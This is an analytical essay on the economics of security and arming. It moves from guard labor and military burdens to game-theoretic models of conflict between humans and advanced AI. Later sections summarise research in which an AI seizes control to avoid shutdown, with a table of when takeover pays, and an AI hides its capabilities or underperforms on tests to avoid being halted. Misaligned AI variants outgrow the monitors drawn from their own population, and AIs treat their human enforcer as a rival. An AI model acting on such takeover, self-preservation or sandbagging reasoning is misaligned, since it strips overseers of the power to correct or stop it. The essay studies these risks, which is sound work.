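Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?* objects that the count of protective workers includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and that only about a third of those counted are private security guards. CEPR's *Employment Challenges Facing Security Guards* reports that the US had more than 850,000 guards in 2022, 86 percent of them in the private sector.

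A wider definition gives a much higher number. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, include occupations devoted to "labor extraction," or getting employees to work. By their count, guard labor rose from 19.5 percent of the US labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. But a supervisor who checks that people are working usually also helps them get the work done, so it seems wrong to count all of this labor as spending on security.

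Skaperdas and Vaidya cite two estimates for the United States. Laband and Sophocleus put the cost of trying to bring about or prevent transfers of wealth at nearly a trillion dollars in 1985, about a quarter of US output. Their estimate covers both physical conflict and persuasion. Antioch estimated that persuasion, broadly defined, made up as much as 30 percent of US GDP in 2012.

These totals overstate the waste because some of the spending is useful to others. A lawsuit, for example, can bring out the truth and make property more secure for people who were not in court. Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge these benefits but say they are very hard to estimate. So the burden of security within a rich, peaceful country could range from about 3 percent to more than 25 percent, depending mostly on what one counts.

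None of these figures includes what people never produce because they expect to lose it. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of two regions in southern Italy where mafia activity suddenly intensified. Output per person was 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, because private investment shrank. Two studies of civil wars estimate average losses of 9 percent of GDP and 17.5 percent of GDP per person. People in such places respond like the farmers who grew roots instead of grain, so a society can spend little on security and still lose a lot of output.

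### How much output do these burdens imply is at risk?

In the model with partly secure output, the burden at m = 1 is half the insecure share, so a burden of 2.5 percent implies that 5 percent of output is open to seizure. For other values of m, one can solve the same formula for k. If b is the burden,

k = 2b / (m(1 − b) + b)

The table applies this to some of the burdens on record.

| Burden | Implied insecure share at m = 0.5 | At m = 1 | At m = 2 |
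|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (world, 2025) | 9.8% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 7.5% (Russia, 2025) | 28% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 40% (Ukraine, 2025) | Impossible | 80% | 50% |
| 50% (roughly the United States, 1943) | Impossible | 100% | 67% |
| 67% (Germany and Soviet Union, 1943) | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |

"Impossible" means that two equal rivals would not arm so heavily even if all their output were at risk.

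In these estimates, a small part of the world's output is worth fighting over in peacetime, and nearly all of it is in a total war. That pattern looks reasonable, but the estimates change a great deal with assumptions that nobody can check, most obviously decisiveness (m). For the world as a whole, the implied share of output worth fighting over is four times as large at m = 0.5 as at m = 2.

The choice of model matters as much. A burden of two thirds fits this model only if m is at least 2. It also fits the fight over 200 acres at m = 0.8, if two patient rivals expect to keep the land they win, and a winner-take-all fight over harvests at m = 1, if each side values output by its square root. All three descriptions seem plausible for Germany and the Soviet Union in 1943, so we cannot tell from the burden alone which is right.

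Even an accurate burden figure can be misleading if aid pays for part of the spending. Deducting aid lowers Ukraine's burden from 40 percent to 15, which reduces the implied insecure share at m = 1 from 80 percent to about 30.

The number of rivals makes less difference. With n equal rivals at m = 1, the burden is k(n − 1)/n. A burden of 2.5 percent therefore implies an insecure share of 2.8 percent with ten rivals and 5 percent with two.

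### Low spending without much safety

The formula assumes that states arm only because others could take their output, and that only their own arms would prevent this. In practice, a state can have a low military burden even when much is at risk.

Nuclear weapons are one reason the military burden can be low even when much of output is insecure. If a war would destroy 90 percent of the contested output, and the rivals split the surplus from keeping the peace, they have little reason to arm. At m = 1, a burden of 2.5 percent would then imply that 41 percent of output is insecure, instead of 5 percent.

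Norms have a similar effect. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, rivals divide contested income partly by force and partly by an equal split, and they arm in proportion to the weight given to force. If that weight were one fifth, a burden of 2.5 percent would imply an insecure share of 25 percent. Skaperdas and Vaidya think the international norms of the decades after 1945 are weakening, and expect more arming as a result. World spending has risen for 11 years in a row, which is consistent with their view, though Russia's war in Ukraine explains part of the rise more directly.

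Alliances also affect how much a country spends. Germany's burden rose from 1.1 percent in 2016 to 2.3 percent in 2025. At m = 1, that would mean the insecure share of German output had doubled, from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. But SIPRI attributes Europe's higher spending partly to doubts about the US security guarantee, so Germany may instead expect to provide more of its own defense.

Allies also agree on what to spend, which makes their burdens even harder to interpret as separate best replies. In 2025, the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, set a common target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035, although some border Russia and others are an ocean away. Up to 1.5 percentage points of this can go to loosely defined "defence- and security-related spending." SIPRI warns that governments may relabel civilian projects to meet the target, and cites Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to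 Sicily.

A state may also spend little because it cannot collect more. The king with a burden of 4 percent would have an insecure share of 8 percent at m = 1, which is implausibly low for a society that built walls around its towns. If a state is spending all it can raise, its burden gives only a lower bound on the insecure share.

These four problems all lower the estimate, but others raise it. Governments also buy arms for prestige, to support domestic industry or to control their own people. The United States accounts for a third of world military spending, and SIPRI lists military dominance in the Western Hemisphere among American goals. Little of that spending protects American output from seizure. I would therefore not treat 5 percent as a lower or upper bound.

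### States that are missing from the record

Some states may have armed too little, lost a war and disappeared. Later averages would then omit their low burdens and overstate how heavily armed states originally were. Suppose half of 100 states have a burden of 2 percent and half have 6 percent. If rivals conquer 20 of the first group and five of the second, the average burden rises from 4 percent to 4.4 percent.

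Heavy arming can also cause states to collapse. Russia and Austria-Hungary broke down in the First World War partly because their economies could not support the war effort. The record may therefore be missing both states that armed too little and states that armed too much, and it is hard to say which omission matters more.

The wartime peaks also suffer from selection, because countries that fight total wars tend to be those that can mobilize for them. Harrison remarks that Germany and Japan would never have attacked the leading industrial powers if they had been poor farming countries the size of Liechtenstein. The peaks are therefore weak evidence of what an average state could reach.

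SIPRI's regional totals for 2025 also leave out some existing states, including North Korea, Eritrea, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these are heavily militarized, so the published ranking of military burdens may omit some of the highest. The map in SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026) has a category for countries with no military spending. The best-known is Costa Rica, which abolished its army after a civil war in 1948. Under the ratio form, such a country would lose everything to any armed neighbor, so Costa Rica's survival is some evidence for the difference form, or for the strength of norms.

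### Which patterns might hold for other agents?

The world average of 2.5 percent is probably the least useful number for predicting how much other kinds of agents would arm, because it reflects the alliances, nuclear weapons, norms and tax systems of modern states.

The gap between peace and war is more informative. The peaks of 1943 were around 20 times today's average, so a few years of war can involve more arms spending than decades of peace. An agent that spent 2.5 percent of its resources on arms for 95 years and 50 percent for five would average 4.9 percent, and anyone who observed it only in peacetime would miss the half of its arms spending that fell in those five years.

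The share of resources that a country devotes to defense can also change quickly. Defense work took up 1.8 percent of the US labor force in fiscal 1940, 25.7 percent two years later and 5.3 percent by 1947. An agent that can convert its resources this quickly has less reason to keep a large standing force. But if its rivals can convert theirs just as fast, it can take little reassurance from the small share of resources they now spend on defense.

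Even the most heavily mobilized states seem to have spent no more than somewhat over 70 percent on security, because they still had to feed their soldiers and workers. Since that limit comes from human needs, an agent that needed fewer resources to keep itself running could spend a larger share, and one whose upkeep took most of its resources would have to spend a smaller one.

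## Do the models' assumptions hold for advanced AI agents?

An advanced AI could do things the contest models don't allow for, such as copying itself or showing a rival its code. A few writers have applied conflict economics to AI, and each had to choose which of the usual assumptions to keep.

### An AI that can buy strength

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) changes Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model by adding an AI that wants to make paperclips and can use resources to become stronger. The AI starts with nothing. Each human has some wealth and a fixed strength, and the AI can take everything from anyone weaker than itself.

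The AI keeps buying strength as long as its next victim owns more than the extra strength costs. Suppose humans own 100 units, divided equally among them, and the strength to rob the weakest fraction y of them costs c × y² units. If c is 40, the AI spends 40 units to take all 100, leaving 60 for paperclips. If c is 100, it robs only the weakest half, spending 25 units to take 50.

Gans then argued that the paperclip AI might never start gaining power. He assumed that an AI can gain power only by switching on a separate AI that specializes in gaining power. That specialist would soon be stronger than its maker and would use every resource to become stronger still. The paperclip AI would foresee this and refuse to create it, for the same reason that humans worry about creating a powerful AI. It would then have to trade for its resources.

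The weakest assumption is that an AI must rely on a separate specialist. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and that his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. The humans in his model also cannot join forces or arm in response, which makes them easy to rob one at a time.

### An AI that lives off human work

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers an AI that cares nothing for humans and wants their resources. If punishing theft would harm humans less than the theft itself, the AI trades with them. If the AI is too strong to punish but humans can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes a moderate amount so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, it may still tax them rather than take everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce.

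Suppose the AI can take either 100 units now and 20 in every later season, or 50 in every season. Let δ (delta) be the value today of a unit next season. Taxing is better if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.625. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that designers who make an AI short-sighted to stop it from seeking power could make it more predatory.

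Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay in advance, because humans could threaten to produce only what they need for themselves. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither impose credible sanctions nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

This depends on human output being worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same land and energy. Suppose it could displace humans and make 70 units a season by itself. The 20 in the formula then becomes 70, and taking everything is better at every δ. A more patient AI is now more willing to take everything, because it expects to use the land for longer.

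Thompson replies by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI might be better than humans at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them, because it has more valuable uses for its computing power. But Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something to the AI's output, not that they add more than the share of resources they need.

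In Mohseni's own model, humans and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. If the AI doesn't care about humans, the largest share it will leave them equals the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation plus the fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. Suppose humans need 20 percent of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce only 70 percent as much without them, it would be willing to leave them up to 30 percent. If it could produce 90 percent as much, their cooperation would get them at most 10 percent, so they could reach 20 percent only if they could also destroy at least a tenth of its output.

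Once an AI no longer needs or fears humans, humans stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If its goal is unbounded, the weight it must put on their welfare to keep them that well off approaches 100 percent as its capability grows. With a bounded goal, the required weight stays below some limit under 100 percent. Mohseni assumes that AI will need humans less as it becomes more capable, and nobody in the model chooses how much to arm.

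### An AI that expects to be switched off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studied an AI that earns one unit of reward at each step until humans shut it down, which they do with probability p per step. At any time, the AI can remove this risk for good by seizing control at a one-time cost C. If it never does, its expected reward is

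1/(1 − δ(1 − p))

If it seizes control at once, it misses the first step's reward and gets δ/(1 − δ) − C.

The third column of the table follows from Saklakov's formula. The last column adds the possibility that the takeover fails and leaves the AI with nothing.

| Value of next step's reward (δ) | Shutdown risk per step (p) | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Lowest chance of success worth trying if C = 0 |
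|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.8 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 | 58% |

Saklakov concludes that peace cannot last if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, because humans who understand this will shut it down first. His weakest assumption is that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, a patient AI with a 1 percent shutdown risk would try only if its chance of success were at least slightly better than even, even if it gave up nothing to make the attempt.

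An AI with a bounded goal may need much higher odds of success still before a takeover is worthwhile. If the AI cares only about finishing its task and has to survive just ten more steps to do so, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing under human control. It should then refuse any takeover with a lower chance of success.

The AI in this model has no reason to attack if p is zero, since it would lose C and one step's reward by taking over and gain nothing. So the conflict comes from a commitment problem, because humans cannot credibly promise to leave the AI running. But such a promise would remove their protection against an AI that wanted more than to be left alone.

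### Does an AI act as a single agent?

Contest models treat each side as one decision-maker with fixed preferences. An AI might fit this description better than a group of people whose members shirk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers can easily duplicate software and spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. If all the copies share one goal, none of them gains by leaving the work to the others.

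This could greatly increase arming. Suppose a group of 1,000 competes with a rival for a prize of 100, with m = 1. If each member values only his own thousandth of the prize, the group spends almost nothing and the rival spends about 0.1. If every member values the whole prize, each side spends 25. The stability limit at m = 1 would also apply more strictly to such an AI than to Hausken's loosely organized groups.

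Present systems don't clearly fit the assumption that an agent has a fixed goal. Copies of one language model work for different users on different tasks, and their behavior can change with their instructions. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that even developers cannot tell by inspection what their systems are trying to maximize. A defense burden calculated from a fixed goal may therefore mean little for these systems.

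Goals could also change as some variants of an AI spread faster than others. In Mohseni's model, variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 percent of their resources and misaligned variants leave nothing. The misaligned variants spread unless sanctions take, on average, at least 20 percent of their resources.

If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Suppose the monitors initially catch 80 percent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more.

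If an agent's goals change, a settlement becomes less stable, because a rival cannot be sure that later variants of the agent will keep the deal. The effect on the defense burden is less clear, because variants that disagree may fight each other but may also do less for their common defense.

### What if one side is much stronger?

In the paradox of power, a poor rival can catch up by arming heavily, but this assumes that a unit of arms is equally effective on both sides. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units each, m is 1 and everything they produce is open to seizure, but each unit of the AI's arms is as effective as 100 of the humans'. Solving the two arming conditions again gives 9 units of arms for the AI and 91 for the humans, who still win only 9 percent of the time.

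If the two compete for a prize of 100 and can keep everything else they own, each spends only about one unit. A large gap in strength therefore pushes the weaker side's burden toward 100 percent if losing would take everything it owns, and toward zero if it can give up the prize and keep the rest. Under the difference form, the weaker side might submit without arming.

Rapid changes in strength may threaten peace more than a gap in strength does. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that sudden jumps in AI capability would make it hard for humans and AI to make credible bargains.

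Suppose humans and an AI share a harvest of 100 units in each of ten seasons. A fight would destroy a tenth of that season's harvest and every later one, and the winner would keep all the rest. The odds are even now, but from next season the AI would win 90 percent of the time. If the humans fight now, they can expect 45 units a season, or 450 in total. If they settle, they can get at most 100 this season, and the AI then has to leave them only 9 in each later season, which is what they could expect from fighting then. That totals 181, so even getting the whole harvest this season would not make up for the later loss.

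*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states, which might attack a rival before it can build a superintelligent AI. Both predictions are about future systems and depend on how fast capability grows and whether the weaker side expects the change.

Humans may not know how capable an AI is. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities whether or not it is aligned. Hiding would therefore not be evidence of bad intentions, but it would make capability tests uninformative. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on such tests.

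### Could AI agents make binding promises?

Rivals in the basic models cannot commit to disarming, but software agents might be able to if each can read the other's code before either acts.

Suppose two agents have 100 units each, m is 1 and all their output is open to seizure. Each submits a program that will choose its arms. One such program makes no arms if the other program is identical, and otherwise makes 50 units of arms. If both agents submit this program, neither arms and each expects 100 units of output. An agent that submits anything else faces 50 units of arms and can expect at most 50 units of output, so neither gains by switching. The defense burden falls from 50 percent to zero without an outside enforcer.

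An exact match is fragile, since one extra comment in the code would break the deal. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that cooperate whenever a proof or simulation shows that the other program will cooperate. But Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on transparency and commitment as "still very much theoretical." An agent would also have to verify that the code it sees is the code its rival runs, and that the rival has no other weapons. With today's language models, even someone who has every number in the network may not be able to tell what the model will do.

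Another proposal is for two agents to merge their goals by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of both. This would end their rivalry, but it keeps resources out of arms only if they fix the weights before either arms. If they instead set the weights by their odds in a fight, each first puts 50 units into arms to improve its weight, like farmers who divide a harvest by the odds.

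Agents that are near-copies of each other might not need a promise to avoid arming. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument, accepted by some decision theorists, that an agent facing a sufficiently similar opponent should expect that opponent to make the same choice it does. Such an agent would compare only the outcomes in which both choose the same level of arms, and the best of those is the one in which neither arms.

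An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose two agents have a harvest of 100 to divide, a fight would burn half of it, and their odds are even, so each expects 25 from a fight. If one agent commits first to fighting unless it gets 70, it will get 70, because the other prefers 30 to 25. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows enough to do so wisely. If both make this commitment before learning of the other's, they fight.

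*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that agents might make partial commitments early and leave the rest until they have learned more. They could also open channels to check what the other has promised. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* warns that failed bargains could do far more damage as AI systems become more powerful.

The clearest precedent for an automated threat is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Leaving less to human judgment made the threat more credible but also reduced the chance to correct a mistake. So while binding promises can cut arming sharply, binding threats can cause a fight over a dispute that rivals would otherwise have settled.

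### Do returns diminish when weapons are software?

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the ratio form with m = 1 as well suited to decisions about cybersecurity spending, because each additional unit brings less benefit than the one before. This seems reasonable for a company that fixes its worst weaknesses first. It is less convincing for an attacker who has found a weakness that many companies share, since attacking the thousandth target may take very little extra effort.

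Copying can raise the decisiveness of a conflict. Suppose an agent spends half of its arms budget G on research and half on computers. Research determines how effective each copy of its software is, and computers determine how many copies it can run. Its fighting strength is the product of the two, (G/2) × (G/2), so doubling the budget makes it four times as strong. If the odds depend on the ratio of fighting strengths, they depend on the square of the ratio of budgets, and the decisiveness parameter m rises from 1 to 2.

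In the fight over harvests, this raises the burden from 50 to 67 percent if everything can be seized. It also makes domination more likely when winners can use their gains in the next fight, because a balance then requires m to be below 1.

The effect is weaker if research has diminishing returns. If doubling the effectiveness of each copy takes four times as much research, m rises only to 1.5. The effect disappears if research leaks, because both sides can then run equally good software and only the number of copies matters. Defenders can also copy a repair to every computer they own.

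An early lead may matter more when each generation of software helps to build the next. Nagaraj and Lee compare the race between attackers and defenders to a patent race, in which the outcome depends on how efficiently each side turns investment into capability. Their equations have a boundary between containment and a runaway race. They did not solve for an equilibrium in which both sides plan ahead, so the boundary may be different when they do.

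### When computing power is both guns and butter

In the valley, time spent making weapons can't be spent farming. A computer that designs medicines could instead look for weaknesses in a rival's network, and its owner may be able to switch it between the two tasks within minutes.

Productive equipment may also have some military value while it is producing, for example because its owner can threaten to switch it over. Suppose every unit a side leaves in production also counts as a fraction a of a unit of arms. With two equal rivals, m = 1 and all output open to seizure, the share of resources that each sets aside purely for arms becomes

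(1 − 2a)/(2 − 2a)

Each side puts 50 percent of its resources into dedicated weapons at a = 0, 33 percent at a = 0.25 and none at a = 0.5. Its output rises from 50 units to 67 and then 100, but its total fighting strength stays at 50 units. An observer who looked only for dedicated weapons would see complete disarmament at a = 0.5, although both sides could fight as hard as before.

A richer side also gains strength without spending on arms. Suppose one side has 140 units, the other has 60, and a is 0.5. The richer side sets nothing aside for arms. The poorer side sets aside 37 units and still wins only 41 percent of the time. If production had no military value, the two sides would have equal odds.

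When the same equipment serves both production and defense, the measured burden of arming is lower, but peace may be harder to keep. A rival's investment in production becomes a reason to arm, and an agreement to limit weapons is hard to verify if it restricts what computers do rather than how many there are.

### Rivals that can multiply

The number of farmers in the valley changes only when someone moves in with his own labor. An AI can copy itself in minutes, but a copy brings no resources of its own and becomes a new rival only if its goal differs from the original's.

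Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of resources, m is 1 and everything is open to seizure. They spend 100 units on arms in total. If each splits into two agents that no longer trust each other, the four rivals have 50 units each and spend 150 in total. If the original two merge instead, they spend nothing. Arms spending therefore depends on the number of separate goals, which could be far smaller than the number of running copies.

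Copies with a shared goal can still exploit some contests by entering as separate contestants. At m = 0.5, a side with 60 units of arms beats a side with 40 about 55 percent of the time. If the larger side splits its arms equally between two contestants that the rules treat as unrelated, one of the two wins 63 percent of the time. Hammond and colleagues discuss giving each AI agent a unique identifier so that it can build up a reputation. Identifiers that linked copies to a common owner could also prevent them from competing as unrelated contestants.

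Thompson argues that competition between AIs would protect humans, who could move to whichever AI took the least. Mohseni agrees that competition raises the human share, but only up to the fraction of AI output that depends on humans. If AI output stops depending on humans, they gain nothing from having several AIs to choose from. Saklakov conjectures that one aggressive AI among many could start a wider conflict.

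### Who enforces the rules?

Of the models' assumptions, anarchy fits present AI systems worst. AI agents run on computers that people own, under laws that people enforce, and their developers can change or retire them. If a company uses AI agents against a competitor, the competitor can generally still go to court. As long as the law protects most of what such companies own, the models predict a low burden.

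Human control is imperfect even over simpler machines. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders made the fall worse, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. In 2003, an American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. An enforcer who reacts more slowly than the agents, or relies on their advice, may fail to secure property that the law protects.

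A future AI might also treat the enforcer as a rival. An enforcer that protects AI agents from each other reduces their need to arm against each other. But if it can also switch them off, it gives them the reason to seize control that Saklakov describes. A stronger enforcer can therefore lead agents to arm less against each other but more against the enforcer, unless they expect resistance to fail or don't mind being switched off.

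Legal scholars have proposed letting AIs make contracts and own property, so that they have more to gain from keeping the peace. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AIs' capabilities and letting them take part in democratic institutions. Mohseni replies that property rights protect humans only while the value of trading with humans, or the threat they pose, outweighs what an AI would gain by breaking the law. Once that is no longer true, enforcement has to come from another AI or from a constraint built into the AI. Humans would then have to trust the enforcer's goals or the constraint, and would have lost most of their power to correct a mistake.
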